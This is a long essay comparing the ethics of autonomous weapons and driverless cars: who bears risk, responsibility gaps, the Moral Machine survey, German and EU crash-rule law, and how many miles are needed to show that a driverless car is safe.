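This difference also affects how engineers learn from mistakes. A carmaker can treat every death as a possible sign of a fault and look for the cause. A weapons maker first has to find out who died, because the weapon is meant to kill soldiers but not civilians.

In another respect, the car has the harder task. An attack drone that cannot tell whether someone is a soldier can nearly always hold its fire, though this may harm its own side. A car travelling at 70 mph has no equivalent option, because braking, swerving and carrying on can each kill somebody.

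### Who is in danger

The laws of war allow soldiers to attack enemy soldiers because they are soldiers. Volunteers accepted that status when they enlisted, but conscripts, who make up a large part of many armies, had little choice. The same laws protect civilians unless they take part in the fighting, and most civilians never agreed to be near it.

Nobody on the road has a status that makes it lawful to kill them. A passenger in a driverless taxi chose the ride, but a cyclist in the next lane did not and may not know that the car is driverless. Citizens can, however, vote for governments that set the conditions for driverless cars, or lobby a regulator to remove them from the streets. Civilians in an enemy country have no such influence over the army attacking them.

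### What the law asks of the machine

Under the rule of distinction, an attacker may attack only combatants and military objectives. Under proportionality, an attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. A machine that attacks without human approval therefore needs to determine whom it may kill, and a person's status can change within seconds, for example when a soldier drops his rifle and raises his hands.

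Where the machine operates matters as much as how well it recognises targets. Suppose, with invented figures, that a drone attacks 95% of the military vehicles it sees and wrongly attacks 2% of the civilian ones:

| | Near the front | In a town |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles in view | 95 | 5 |
| Civilian vehicles in view | 5 | 95 |
| Military vehicles it attacks | 90.25 | 4.75 |
| Civilian vehicles it attacks | 0.1 | 1.9 |
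| Share of its attacks that hit civilian vehicles | 0.1% | 29% |

The same software might be lawful in one place and plainly unlawful in the other. Whoever releases the drone needs to know roughly who is in the area, but that information may be out of date by the time the drone arrives.

Traffic law, by contrast, has no category of people whom a car may hit. A car's software distinguishes a cyclist from a pedestrian mainly to predict how each will move. Vehicle safety rules require the maker to keep unreasonable danger off the road, and liability law determines who pays after a crash. The law on the road still allows for some deaths, since a government that sets a 30 mph speed limit knows that fewer people would die at 20. But nobody may knowingly run over a pedestrian to gain some larger benefit, whereas a commander may lawfully kill civilians in an attack if the military advantage is great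 enough.

### An enemy who wants the machine to fail

Pedestrians want a car to recognise them, but soldiers try to deceive an enemy drone by hiding, using decoys or jamming its signals. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy listed jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failures that could lead a weapon to hit unintended targets, the Federation of American Scientists reported. Such deception can also shift danger to civilians. If one army moves its ammunition in delivery vans, the other side's software may learn to attack delivery vans, including those driven by civilians.

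Jamming also explains much of the demand for autonomous weapons. An Associated Press article published by NDTV describes newer systems in Ukraine that shift towards autonomous functions to stay on target when the enemy jams them. On the road, a machine acts alone because a hazard develops too fast for anyone to step in. A drone may have 18 seconds or several minutes, long enough for a person to supervise it if the enemy had not cut the link.

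People sometimes interfere with driverless cars too. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco stopped them by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, and researchers have fooled sign-recognition software with stickers. Such attacks are illegal and rare, and the people responsible usually want to stop the car or prove a point. An army, by contrast, spends money and sacrifices lives to defeat the other side's weapons, and changes its methods as soon as those weapons improve, so a drone that passed its tests in spring may be unreliable by autumn.

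### What outsiders can learn from each mistake

After the crash in Tempe, federal investigators published a timeline of what Uber's software had detected, to a tenth of a second, whereas Ukraine had to search enemy wreckage for clues about the deaths in Zaporizhzhia. Small Wars Journal points out that drones without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes violations harder to prove and easier to deny.

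Democracies are also secretive about their weapons. DefenseScoop found that the Pentagon had released little about how it applies its review process or to which weapons. A defence bill in the US Senate would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Congress might then learn about mistakes that the public never hears of. Road reporting has gaps too, such as Tesla's redactions, but a regulator, an insurer or a victim's lawyer can often demand the records.

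Driverless cars also provide far more experience to learn from, because they drive in ordinary traffic every day. The alleged test near Chasiv Yar involved ten drones. Even if all ten attacked only soldiers, we would learn little, because a weapon that picked the wrong target 26% of the time would still have a 5% chance of getting ten right in a row. Armies could collect larger samples with more drones, but they often couldn't confirm whom each one had killed.

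### The people the machine would replace

Human drivers have a long, well-documented safety record. The World Health Organization estimates that about 1.19 million people die on the roads each year, and governments publish deaths per mile, so a carmaker knows what death rate a self-driving car has to beat.

Soldiers have no comparable record. Nobody counts the times they could have fired and did not, so there is no reliable rate of wrongful attacks. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that a machine could behave better than people because it would not act out of fear or revenge. He cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. About a tenth admitted to mistreating them, for example by hitting someone or damaging property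 unnecessarily.

The survey shows that human soldiers set a low standard in some wars, but it doesn't show that existing machines would meet it. Crashes usually result from carelessness, drink or tiredness, which software can avoid. Some of the worst killings in war, however, are deliberate. A drone without anger can still carry out an order to kill civilians that a soldier might refuse, so autonomous weapons would make such killings easier for a commander whose own troops were unwilling.

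### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made one of the best-known arguments against autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly tried to surrender. A human pilot who did this would be a war criminal. Sparrow considers whom we could blame when an AI is flying the aircraft.

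The programmers may have warned that the machine could attack the wrong people, and if it makes its own choices, they could not have predicted this one. The commander gave no such order and could not control what the machine chose. The machine cannot suffer, so punishing it would be meaningless. Sparrow concludes that nobody could fairly be held responsible. He thinks a war is just only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it, partly because this is a minimal form of respect for the enemy. He therefore thinks armies should not use such weapons.

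Johannes Himmelreich, who also doubted that cars would face trolley dilemmas, argues in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019) that commanders can have enough control over whether a weapon causes harm to be responsible for it, even though they don't choose each target. Michael Robillard goes further in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018), arguing that it is incoherent to treat the weapon as making real moral decisions while denying that it can be responsible for them. He thinks the decisions belong to the people who designed and deployed it.

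These replies hold up well for the weapons that exist now. A drone that runs object-recognition software is nothing like the pilot Sparrow imagines. Someone who orders it to destroy anything in an area is about as responsible for the result as someone who lays mines there. Sparrow's argument may become stronger as machines become more capable and less predictable. For now, the larger problem is evidence, because an officer who is responsible can escape blame if nobody can reconstruct what happened.

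In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller offer a reply that applies equally well to cars. Engineers build things to a tolerance, an accepted rate of failure. If a regulator sets a reasonable tolerance and a machine stays within it, some deaths may be nobody's fault, just as nobody may be to blame when a sound bridge collapses in an extraordinary storm. They think the more important moral issue is whether the machine redistributes risk fairly, and that there is a public duty to regulate its design.

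Sparrow's premise is also less convincing on the road. People already accept that some road deaths are nobody's fault, for example when a healthy driver has a sudden heart attack. A victim's family is owed an explanation and compensation, and a maker can provide both without anyone having committed a crime. But this excuses only failures within the tolerance. In the Tempe death, investigators could identify and criticise choices that Uber's managers had made. The death therefore left no responsibility gap in Sparrow's sense, even though the courts convicted only the person supervising the car.

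### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser (2015) object to autonomous weapons on two grounds in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*. They argue that no list of rules can capture moral judgement, so a machine cannot reproduce it. They also think that even if a machine made the same choices as a good soldier, or better ones, something would be missing, because it would not act for the right reasons.

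They compare the machine to a racist who joins an army fighting a just war because he wants to kill people of a certain ethnicity. He attacks only lawful targets and breaks no rules, yet most people would think it wrong to send him. The machine has no hatred, so it is more like a soldier who feels nothing for other people and is indifferent to the moral reasons for and against killing them. The objection does not settle the matter, since a machine that saved many more civilians might still be the better choice.

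Taken broadly, the objection that autonomous weapons don't act for moral reasons would also condemn driverless cars. It would even condemn airbags and automatic brakes, which hardly anyone considers morally defective for lacking good motives. A defender of the objection could reply that reasons matter most when one person intends to kill another. On this view, the target of an attack is owed a justification for why he in particular must die, but braking for a child needs no such justification.

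That reply works for most of what a car does, but it is weaker if the car swerves into a cyclist who was in no danger in order to spare several other people. Nobody intends the cyclist's death, but the car still risks her life for the sake of others, and her family could reasonably ask who thought this was justified and why. One could again answer, as Robillard does, that the reasons are those of the people who set the policy. If they thought seriously about the policy and can defend it, somebody did act for a reason, although long before the crash and without knowing who she was.

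The objection also assumes that human reasons protect people. The poet Robert Graves was sniping in the First World War when he saw a German soldier taking a bath. He disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who shot the soldier. Graves had a humane reason not to fire, which no machine could have had, but it did not protect the soldier.

### When human driving becomes the wrong

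Robert Sparrow wants armies to avoid autonomous weapons, but he takes almost the opposite view of cars. In *When human beings are like drunk robots* (2017), he and Mark Howard argue that selling driverless cars is unethical while they are more dangerous than human drivers, but that human driving should be illegal once driverless cars pose less risk to third parties. They compare human drivers at that point to a robot that drives as badly as a drunk, which nobody would let a company sell if a sober one were available.

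Sparrow's positions on driving and weapons are compatible. A driver has no right to put strangers in extra danger for the pleasure of driving, so a safer self-driving car weakens the case for human driving. Sparrow's argument about weapons concerns what attackers owe the people they intend to kill, and greater accuracy does not settle that.

The argument about self-driving cars depends on which human drivers we compare them with. Drunk and reckless drivers cause a large share of deaths, so the average record is worse than that of a typical sober driver. A car slightly safer than the average might be more dangerous than most of the people it replaced. Safety on dry city streets would not justify banning human drivers from icy mountain roads. A ban could also leave people who can't afford the new cars without transport.

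Total deaths can also fall while deaths in one group rise. Suppose human drivers killed ten pedestrians and four cyclists over a certain distance, while driverless cars would kill four pedestrians and six cyclists. The total would fall from 14 to 10, but cyclists could fairly object to a law requiring everyone to use driverless cars. Sparrow and Howard are right to focus on third parties instead of passengers, but third parties do not all have the same interests.

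A parallel argument for weapons, that it might be wrong to send soldiers if autonomous drones killed fewer civilians per attack, leaves out how often armies attack. An army that risks no troops may attack more often, so total civilian deaths could still rise. Driverless cars have a milder version of this problem, since cheap and convenient rides could lead to more traffic, including more empty cars.

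### Is the road the better place to start?

The decisive advantage of first using machines like these on the road is that a society can change its mind. When Waymo paused its freeway trips, passengers used other streets or other transport. An army that withdraws an autonomous weapon may lose ground to an enemy that keeps using its own. That makes trial and error risky in war, because an army may feel unable to give up a weapon even after it proves dangerous to civilians.

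The absence of an enemy on the road matters nearly as much. A car that has driven safely on a street for a year will probably drive safely there next month, because pedestrians are not trying to defeat it. Past performance is a much poorer guide to how a weapon will behave against people who are studying its weaknesses.

Driverless cars expose bystanders on the road to risks they never agreed to take. A defender of the cars can answer that pedestrians never agreed to human drivers either, and that they would gain if the new cars were safer. This is a good answer as long as everyone's risk falls. If the cars make cyclists less safe to protect pedestrians, the cyclists do not benefit, and the benefit to others does not replace their consent.

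Soldiers also have rules, though they don't always follow them, about whom they may endanger and for what purpose. Traffic law mostly concerns how to avoid collisions, and gives a designer much less guidance on who should bear the risk when a collision is unavoidable. Unlike a weapon, which can hold its fire, a car about to crash cannot wait for people to work out the answer.

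## Who should decide how a car shares out unavoidable harm?

Before a driverless car goes into service, somebody has to decide how it will divide the danger in an unavoidable collision. Nyholm and Smids argue that this decision differs from a trolley case in three ways. In the trolley case, one bystander chooses alone and on the spot, whereas many people can work out a car's crash rules together and change them later. The trolley case also sets aside legal and moral responsibility, which a carmaker can't do because relatives and courts will want to know who is to blame. Finally, the bystander knows who will die, whereas a car has to rely on estimates.

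If a crash rule is a policy, whoever sets it needs some right to impose it on people who never bought or rode in the car. The public, the buyer, the manufacturer or the legislature could set the rule, or everyone could rely on existing traffic laws.

### Asking the public

The Moral Machine, an online game, was by far the largest attempt to find out what the public wants. Awad and colleagues launched it in June 2016 and collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Each dilemma showed a car that was bound to kill one of two groups of one to five characters, and players chose the outcome they preferred.

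The game varied nine factors. Seven described the characters: human or pet, passenger or pedestrian, many or few, male or female, young or old, fit or unfit, and high or low in social status. The other two were whether pedestrians were crossing legally and whether the car had to swerve. Players saw 13 dilemmas in a session. One was completely random, and the other 12 were two each on gender, age, fitness, status, species and number. In those 12, the software randomly set who would die if the car did not swerve, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were breaking the law.

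This randomness let the researchers separate the factors. One player might spare a girl because she is young, and another because she is crossing legally. But over millions of dilemmas, young characters crossed legally about as often as old ones, so legality could not explain why players spared the young more often. The researchers measured each factor by how much it changed a character's probability of survival, averaged over everything else. For age, the difference was 0.49. Since players always spared one group and killed the other, this means they chose the young over the old about 75% of the time.

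Players most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They only weakly preferred to spare pedestrians over passengers. They also tended to spare women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people. Nearly half a million players answered questions about their own age, gender, income, education, politics and religion. Some groups had stronger preferences than others, but no group reversed any preference.

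Countries differed more than these groups did. The researchers sorted the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents into three clusters, based on how similar their results were on the nine factors. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one consists mainly of Latin America and places with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Players from countries with more economic inequality also treated rich and poor characters more unequally.

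*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) lists scores for four countries, rescaled so that 0 is the weakest preference among 117 countries and 1 is the strongest:

| Preference | United States | Mexico | Japan | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparing the young | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Sparing more people | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Sparing people of higher status | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.43 |

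Japan's score of 0.00 means that players in no other country on the list cared less about the number of deaths, not that Japanese players were indifferent to it. A company that followed these preferences would have to change whom its cars protect whenever they crossed a border.

### What the game left out

Players chose to take part, so they may not represent their countries. Awad and colleagues acknowledge this and say that policymakers should not treat the results as the final word. They add that the players probably resemble the internet users who will adopt driverless cars first. But the cars will also put other people at risk. Elderly pedestrians, for example, probably played the game less than students did, and one of the players' strongest preferences was to spare the young over the old.

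The game also forced players to choose, so anyone who thought age should not matter had no way to say so. When psychologists later gave people in the United States and Britain the option of treating everyone equally, most took it. The figure of 0.49 therefore shows whom people would save if they had to pick by age, not that they want cars to pick that way.

Players also couldn't slow the car down, although the dispute over the Santa Monica crash was entirely about speed. Replying to their critics in *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) explain that they left this option out so that nobody could escape the dilemma, but they agree that speed is critically important to the wider debate.

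Another problem is that the Moral Machine presents deaths as certain. Lazar and Klein (2018), in *Why we need more than just data to create ethical driverless cars*, ask how a car should weigh a 10% chance of killing a child against a 50% chance of killing a pensioner. Someone who values both lives equally would put the child at risk, because that risk is smaller. Someone who thinks the child's death would be more than five times as bad would put the pensioner at risk. Both might choose to save the child in the Moral Machine, so its results don't distinguish them, and a large majority for saving the child doesn't show how strong that preference is.

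Lazar and Klein would object even to a perfect survey. They think moral disagreement should be resolved democratically, with citizens debating and justifying their choices to each other, and answering a survey requires neither. A driver who had killed someone could hardly defend herself by saying that most people would have done the same.

The philosopher John Harris, who objects to cars that "target" people, is harsher. He accuses the Moral Machine's creators of proposing to find out whom the public would rather see die, program cars accordingly, and treat the public's agreement as moral permission. Harris thinks public agreement cannot give that permission.

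Awad and colleagues reply that policy experts, not referendums, should settle these trade-offs. They think experts still need to know what the public wants, because public opinion might break a tie when experts disagree, and experts who know they are rejecting a popular view can prepare to explain why. On this reading, the Moral Machine has about the same authority as any other opinion poll, and most of Harris's complaint fails. But in the 2018 paper they also looked forward to machines that would "unerringly follow" the moral preferences a community had agreed on, which is much closer to what Harris attacks.

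The reply also explains why simple dilemmas might matter for ordinary traffic. Suppose that conventional cars kill 100 people and that a regulator can choose between two programs to replace them:

| | Passengers killed | Cyclists killed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional cars | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Program A | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Program B | 1 | 19 | 20 |

Awad and colleagues don't say which program is better, and they say that data from the game can only be a starting point. But there is a good reason to prefer Program A. It cuts deaths by about 80% among passengers and by 75% among cyclists. Program B saves nearly all the passengers but leaves cyclists almost as badly off as before, although cyclists never chose to share the road with the new cars. A cyclist could accept the case for A much more easily than the case for B. This supports Lazar and Klein's view that the reason behind a choice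 is what matters.

### The same answers in 2026

Researchers are still using the Moral Machine's data. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) treats 137 countries as voters. It uses each country's answers to estimate 24 numbers, which represent how much weight that country gives to different features of a dilemma. It then works out how each country would vote on 10,000 randomly generated pairs of outcomes.

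This method could show how often a proposed policy would go against a country's wishes. But it gives a country with 1,000 completed scenarios the same vote as the United States. Giving each player one vote instead would let a few large countries with good internet access decide for everyone. The data cannot show which method is fairer, so even a government that wanted to follow the survey would first have to make a political choice about how to count.

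*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which AI language models judged 10,000 dilemmas of the same type. The researchers scored each model by how close its preferences were to the human averages on all nine factors. The score measures resemblance to the players rather than good judgement, since a model with a perfect score would share their tendency to save executives before homeless people.

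These projects rely on answers from before driverless taxis were common, and only new surveys could show whether opinions have changed since.

### Letting the buyer choose

A car's owner could choose its crash rule. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) found a serious problem with this in six online surveys of 1,928 Americans. Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot* reprints their paper in full.

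In the first survey, 76% of participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second survey, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of lives saved. Participants still tended to favour the sacrifice when they imagined a family member in the car with them.

Their answers changed when the researchers asked what they would buy. On a scale up to 100, the median likelihood of buying a car that protected its passengers at all costs was 50. For a car that would sacrifice the participant and a relative to save more people, it was 19. In another survey, participants divided 100 points between different crash rules. The self-sacrificing rule received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for use in a car they would buy themselves.

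This gap creates a social dilemma. Each person is safest if their own car protects its passengers and everyone else's car minimises deaths, because they ride in their own car but encounter other people's cars as a pedestrian. If everyone therefore buys a protective car, more people die than if everyone had bought one that minimises deaths.

A government could solve the problem by imposing one rule on every car, but participants disliked that too. Average support was below the midpoint of the scale even for a law that would sacrifice only the participant to save ten pedestrians. The median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan warned that regulation might therefore lead to more deaths by delaying the switch to safer cars.

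Some invented figures show how strong that warning could be. Suppose that driverless cars would prevent 20,000 deaths a year, and that a rule for unavoidable collisions would prevent another 100. If the rule delayed the cars by one year, it would take 200 years to make up for the lives lost. But the rule would apply so rarely that it would hardly change buyers' own risk, which should reassure them.

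The surveys have weaknesses. Participants earned 25 cents each, and nobody actually bought a car. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan said that attitudes to such a new issue might not last. The finding about what people consider moral has some support from a different method. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017) had people drive a virtual-reality car towards obstacles in two lanes and choose which lane to take. In one version, they could sacrifice themselves. Participants generally spared as many of the virtual people as they could, though they were in no real danger.

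The part of the result about which car people would buy seems to depend more on how researchers ask the question. *How Perspective-Taking Accessibility Alters Moral Judgments and Consumer Purchasing Behavior* calls the original result important but tries to explain it by whose perspective people consider. Someone asked about buying a car naturally imagines sitting in it, and she might answer differently if the question reminded her that she and her children also cross the road.

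The business has also changed since 2016. Most people who use a driverless car today pay for a ride in one they don't own, so the buyer is a company with thousands of vehicles. Passengers could still prefer a service that promised to put them first, but they would struggle to check the promise. The original problem remains for privately owned cars, and letting owners choose would give the decision to the person with the clearest reason to be biased.

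### Leaving it to the maker

If nobody else decides, the maker does, through the weights and training described earlier. Makers know best what their cars can detect and how well the cars can steer in an emergency. Makers can also correct a bad rule quickly by updating the software.

Carmakers have no special authority to decide whose safety comes first, and they have a commercial reason to favour their customers. A committee of the Council of Europe warned in 2020 that buyers may want their cars to put their own safety first, so competition may not produce the best results for everyone. It suggested that governments might need to standardise the ethical choices built into driving systems.

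The threat of lawsuits gives companies a reason to protect people who aren't their customers, because an injured cyclist can sue too. It might well make companies more careful, but it rewards them for choosing the manoeuvre that is easiest to defend in court, which may not be the one that spreads the danger most fairly. Courts also examine one crash at a time, so they would probably miss a small shift of risk towards cyclists.

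### Relying on traffic law

Traffic law already requires drivers to keep to their lane, give way and brake for hazards. A car that followed these rules would not have to compare people, and others on the road could predict what it would do. In the earlier example of a pedestrian ahead and a cyclist to one side, it would brake in its lane. The total risk would be somewhat higher than if it swerved, but some people would think the extra risk justified to avoid endangering the cyclist.

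Traffic law gives designers little guidance on whom a car should endanger when braking is not enough. A court may excuse a driver who panics and swerves into somebody, but engineers who programmed the same swerve could not claim that they panicked.

One option is to give less protection to people who break the rules. Players in every country preferred to spare pedestrians who were crossing legally, some more strongly than others. Awad and colleagues predict that a rule favouring legal crossers over jaywalkers would be popular in the Netherlands and Singapore but might cause anger in the United States, Sweden and Britain. In the 2018 data, players from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more forgiving of jaywalkers, perhaps because they see more people break rules without punishment.

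Such a rule would be a poor extension of traffic law. The usual penalty for jaywalking is a small fine, if any, and no court would punish it with a higher chance of death. The car may also be wrong about who is at fault. A pedestrian might be in the road because a parked van has blocked the pavement, or because she is too young to understand the signal.

### What Germany decided

Germany addressed the problem first through an expert commission and then through a law. In 2017 its Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving published a set of rules, which Awad and colleagues called the first official attempt to guide such choices. Rule 7 puts human life ahead of animal life in a dilemma, which matches the players' preference. Rule 9 prohibits any distinction based on personal features such as age.

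Rule 9 forbids offsetting victims against each other, but allows that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries in general may be justifiable. It also forbids people who create the risks of traffic from sacrificing those who are not involved. The rule would therefore make it hard to justify a car swerving onto a pavement and killing one bystander to save three people in the road.

In 2021 the German parliament wrote part of this into the country's Road Traffic Act, which the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909) gives with amendments up to May 2026. A car that drives itself without a human driver must have an accident-avoidance system with three properties:

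- Its design must aim to avoid and reduce harm.
- If it cannot avoid harming one of several things the law protects, it must consider how important each is, with human life as the highest priority.
- If it cannot avoid endangering human lives, it must not give them any further weighting based on personal features.

The law clearly rules out saving an executive before a homeless person, but it does not mention numbers, so it is less clear whether a car may hit one person to spare three. A maker could argue that this reduces harm and that the size of a group is not a personal characteristic of anyone in it. An opponent could answer that three lives are worth no more than one, because the law ranks human life above everything else but does not provide for adding lives together.

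These three requirements also don't settle whether a car may favour its passengers. The law accepts European approval as an alternative to a German permit. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) likewise bars weighting people by personal characteristics, but it also bars a car from putting the protection of people inside it ahead of the protection of people outside it. This rules out the option most buyers in the American surveys preferred.

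An inspector could find a term for age in a written formula, but a trained network might learn to treat children differently without any such term. Under the German Act, the maker must formally declare that the car meets the requirements. The owner must store data about crashes, near misses and unplanned swerves, including the car's speed, position and software version. The Act's list does not specifically mention what the car detected or which paths it rejected. An investigator would need both pieces of information to work out why the car hit one person and not another.

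### Should a car spare the child?

The German ban conflicts with one of the Moral Machine's strongest results. Players most often spared the baby, the little girl, the little boy and the pregnant woman. Awad and colleagues warn that a government that gives children no special status will have to explain why, and will face a strong backlash when a car sacrifices a child, though they don't insist that governments follow the players' preference.

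Serious arguments support the public's view. A child who dies loses more years of life than a pensioner, and has not yet had the chance to do most of what people value in a life. Children are also less to blame for being in the road. Many older people would agree, and would want a car to hit them instead of their grandchildren.

The argument for the ban is that everyone has an equal claim to be protected by the state and by the machines it approves. A law that let cars prefer the young would allow every old person to be put in danger because of her age. The preference would also be hard to limit to age. Years of life left depend on health too, so a car that maximised them would have to steer towards people who looked ill. The car would also have to estimate ages in a split second and, as Lazar and Klein point out, it may be unable to distinguish a child from a small adult.

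Ignoring age is also harder than it sounds. Suppose a car must hit either a 10-year-old or a 75-year-old at the same speed. The older person is frailer, so she might have a 20% chance of dying, compared with 8% for the child. If they survive, the child can expect to live another 70 years and the older person another 12.

| Rule | Cost of hitting the child | Cost of hitting the 75-year-old | Whom the car spares |
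|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise deaths | 0.08 deaths | 0.20 deaths | The 75-year-old |
| Minimise years of life lost | 5.6 years | 2.4 years | The child |
| Ignore age | Equal | Equal | Decided by something else, such as staying in lane |

With these numbers, a rule to minimise deaths sends the car towards the child whenever the software takes frailty into account. That would horrify most of the public and probably break German law, because the software would be using age to decide whom to endanger. The only way to comply is to leave age out of the injury estimate, as Geisslinger and colleagues did. The car would then sometimes choose a path with more expected deaths.

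That seems a reasonable trade-off. The conflict with public opinion is probably smaller than the 0.49 suggests, given how many people chose equal treatment when they could. Carmakers can also do much of what people want for children without ranking anyone in a crash. The German ban applies when a car cannot avoid endangering someone's life, so makers can still program cars to slow down near a school, or to leave more room for a child on the pavement because children run into the road without looking. Those precautions would protect far more children than a rule for choosing victims, without disadvantaging older people.

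Germany's method also has advantages over the alternatives. Its parliament can require every maker to follow the same rule, so no company can win customers by offering a car that protects its occupants more at other people's expense. Voters can find out who made the rule and demand a change. A legislature can also protect groups that the public would rank low, such as homeless people. But it cannot set every weight in the software, and an elected majority can be as prejudiced as the people who answer a survey. The legislature should probably decide which factors a car must never consider and how far it may shift risk between groups, and makers should work out the engineering within those limits. Legislators can use surveys to see which of their decisions will need the most explaining.

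### The United Nations rules

Most countries have no law as specific as Germany's, and many base their vehicle standards on rules they agree on at the United Nations. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One of these, a draft regulation on approving such vehicles, reached the Secretary-General on 28 July. It will count as adopted unless governments object within six months of being notified, according to the United Nations (2026).

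Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) says the central principle of that January's draft is that a driving system must be free from unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. This principle covers how well the car drives but does not by itself determine how to divide the remaining danger. Program B, which kills one passenger and 19 cyclists where human drivers would have killed 80 passengers and 20 cyclists, could arguably satisfy it.

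## How safe must the machine be, and can that be known beforehand?

The UN draft measures a driverless car against a competent and careful human driver. Some people would accept a car slightly safer than the average driver, and others want one many times safer. A government also needs a way to tell whether a car meets the standard it picks. This is hard when the standard concerns deaths, because they are so rare per mile that a fleet has to drive an enormous distance before its record is good evidence of its safety.

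### Average, careful or many times safer?

The average driver is the lowest of these standards. In RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves model a policy of allowing sales once driverless cars are 10% safer than the average human driver. From then on, every mile driven by a machine instead of a person should reduce deaths overall. Sparrow and Howard also use human drivers as the baseline for deciding whether a company may sell the cars.

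The average is a flawed standard because it includes drunk and distracted drivers. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) reports that alcohol plays a part in 41% of fatal American crashes and distraction in 10%. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026) puts the American death rate for the first half of 2026 at about 1.02 per 100 million miles driven. Without alcohol-related crashes, the rate would be roughly 0.6, assuming that drunk drivers cover only a small share of the miles. A car that matched the average would then be about 1.7 times as deadly as sober drivers. This is a good reason to prefer the "careful and competent" standard, which British law also uses.

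Waymo uses a similar standard in simulation, where it compares its software with a driver who is unimpaired and looking at the hazard. It compares its record on real roads with that of the average driver instead because, as Waymo explains, nobody knows how many miles people drive unimpaired and attentive.

Bryan Reimer of MIT wants a much bigger margin. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, quotes him as saying that human drivers are a reasonable starting point, but that the cars have to be "magnitudes safer" if companies are to expand. He thinks people expect a robot to do better than a human. Scale is another reason, because a company that runs ten times as many cars at the same death rate will be involved in ten times as many deaths, and all the families could point to the same software.

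### How many miles would prove it?

If a fleet's cars are involved in *r* deaths per mile on average, the chance that they drive *n* miles without a death is about e^(−*rn*). That chance falls to 5% when *rn* reaches 3. So after *n* miles without a death, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. Turned round, the rule gives the number of death-free miles that each standard requires:

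| Standard | Highest acceptable rate, deaths per 100 million miles | Death-free miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average American driver | 1.02 | 294 million |
| Sober driver (rough estimate) | 0.6 | 500 million |
| Ten times safer than average | 0.1 | 2.9 billion |

Kalra and Paddock made this argument when Google's fleet had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously. From the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they calculated a required test distance of 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover it.

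Even a good car will probably be involved in a death sooner or later, and each death increases the number of miles it must drive to show that it is safe enough. For the average-driver standard, the requirement rises from 294 million miles with no deaths to 465 million with one and 617 million with two.

A small safety advantage over human drivers is the hardest to prove. Suppose the test is to drive 294 million miles without a death. A car with a true death rate 10% below average would have a 7% chance of passing, compared with 5% for an average car, so the test barely distinguishes them. A car 90% safer than average would have a 74% chance. By Kalra and Paddock's method, showing that a car is safer than average takes about 24 billion miles when the real difference is 10%. Waymo would need 120 years to drive that far at its pace in the second quarter of 2026, when it drove about 50 million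 miles. If a car's death rate were similar to the human rate, measuring it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles and 96 deaths.

"Driving to Safety", a 2016 RAND report, concluded that test-driving cars before release cannot prove them safe, at least with respect to deaths. Injuries are much more common. Americans reported about 77 for every 100 million miles driven in 2013, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show a lower rate. Waymo's fleet now covers that distance in roughly a week.

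### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the five areas where the company compares them with people. The table compares the number of crashes they were in, regardless of fault, with the number that human drivers would probably have had over the same distance. Some of the counts are approximate because they are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes.

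| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Any airbag opened | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

There were only three serious crashes, but the gap is too wide to be luck. Allowing for chance, the true reduction in serious crashes is probably between 85% and 99%.

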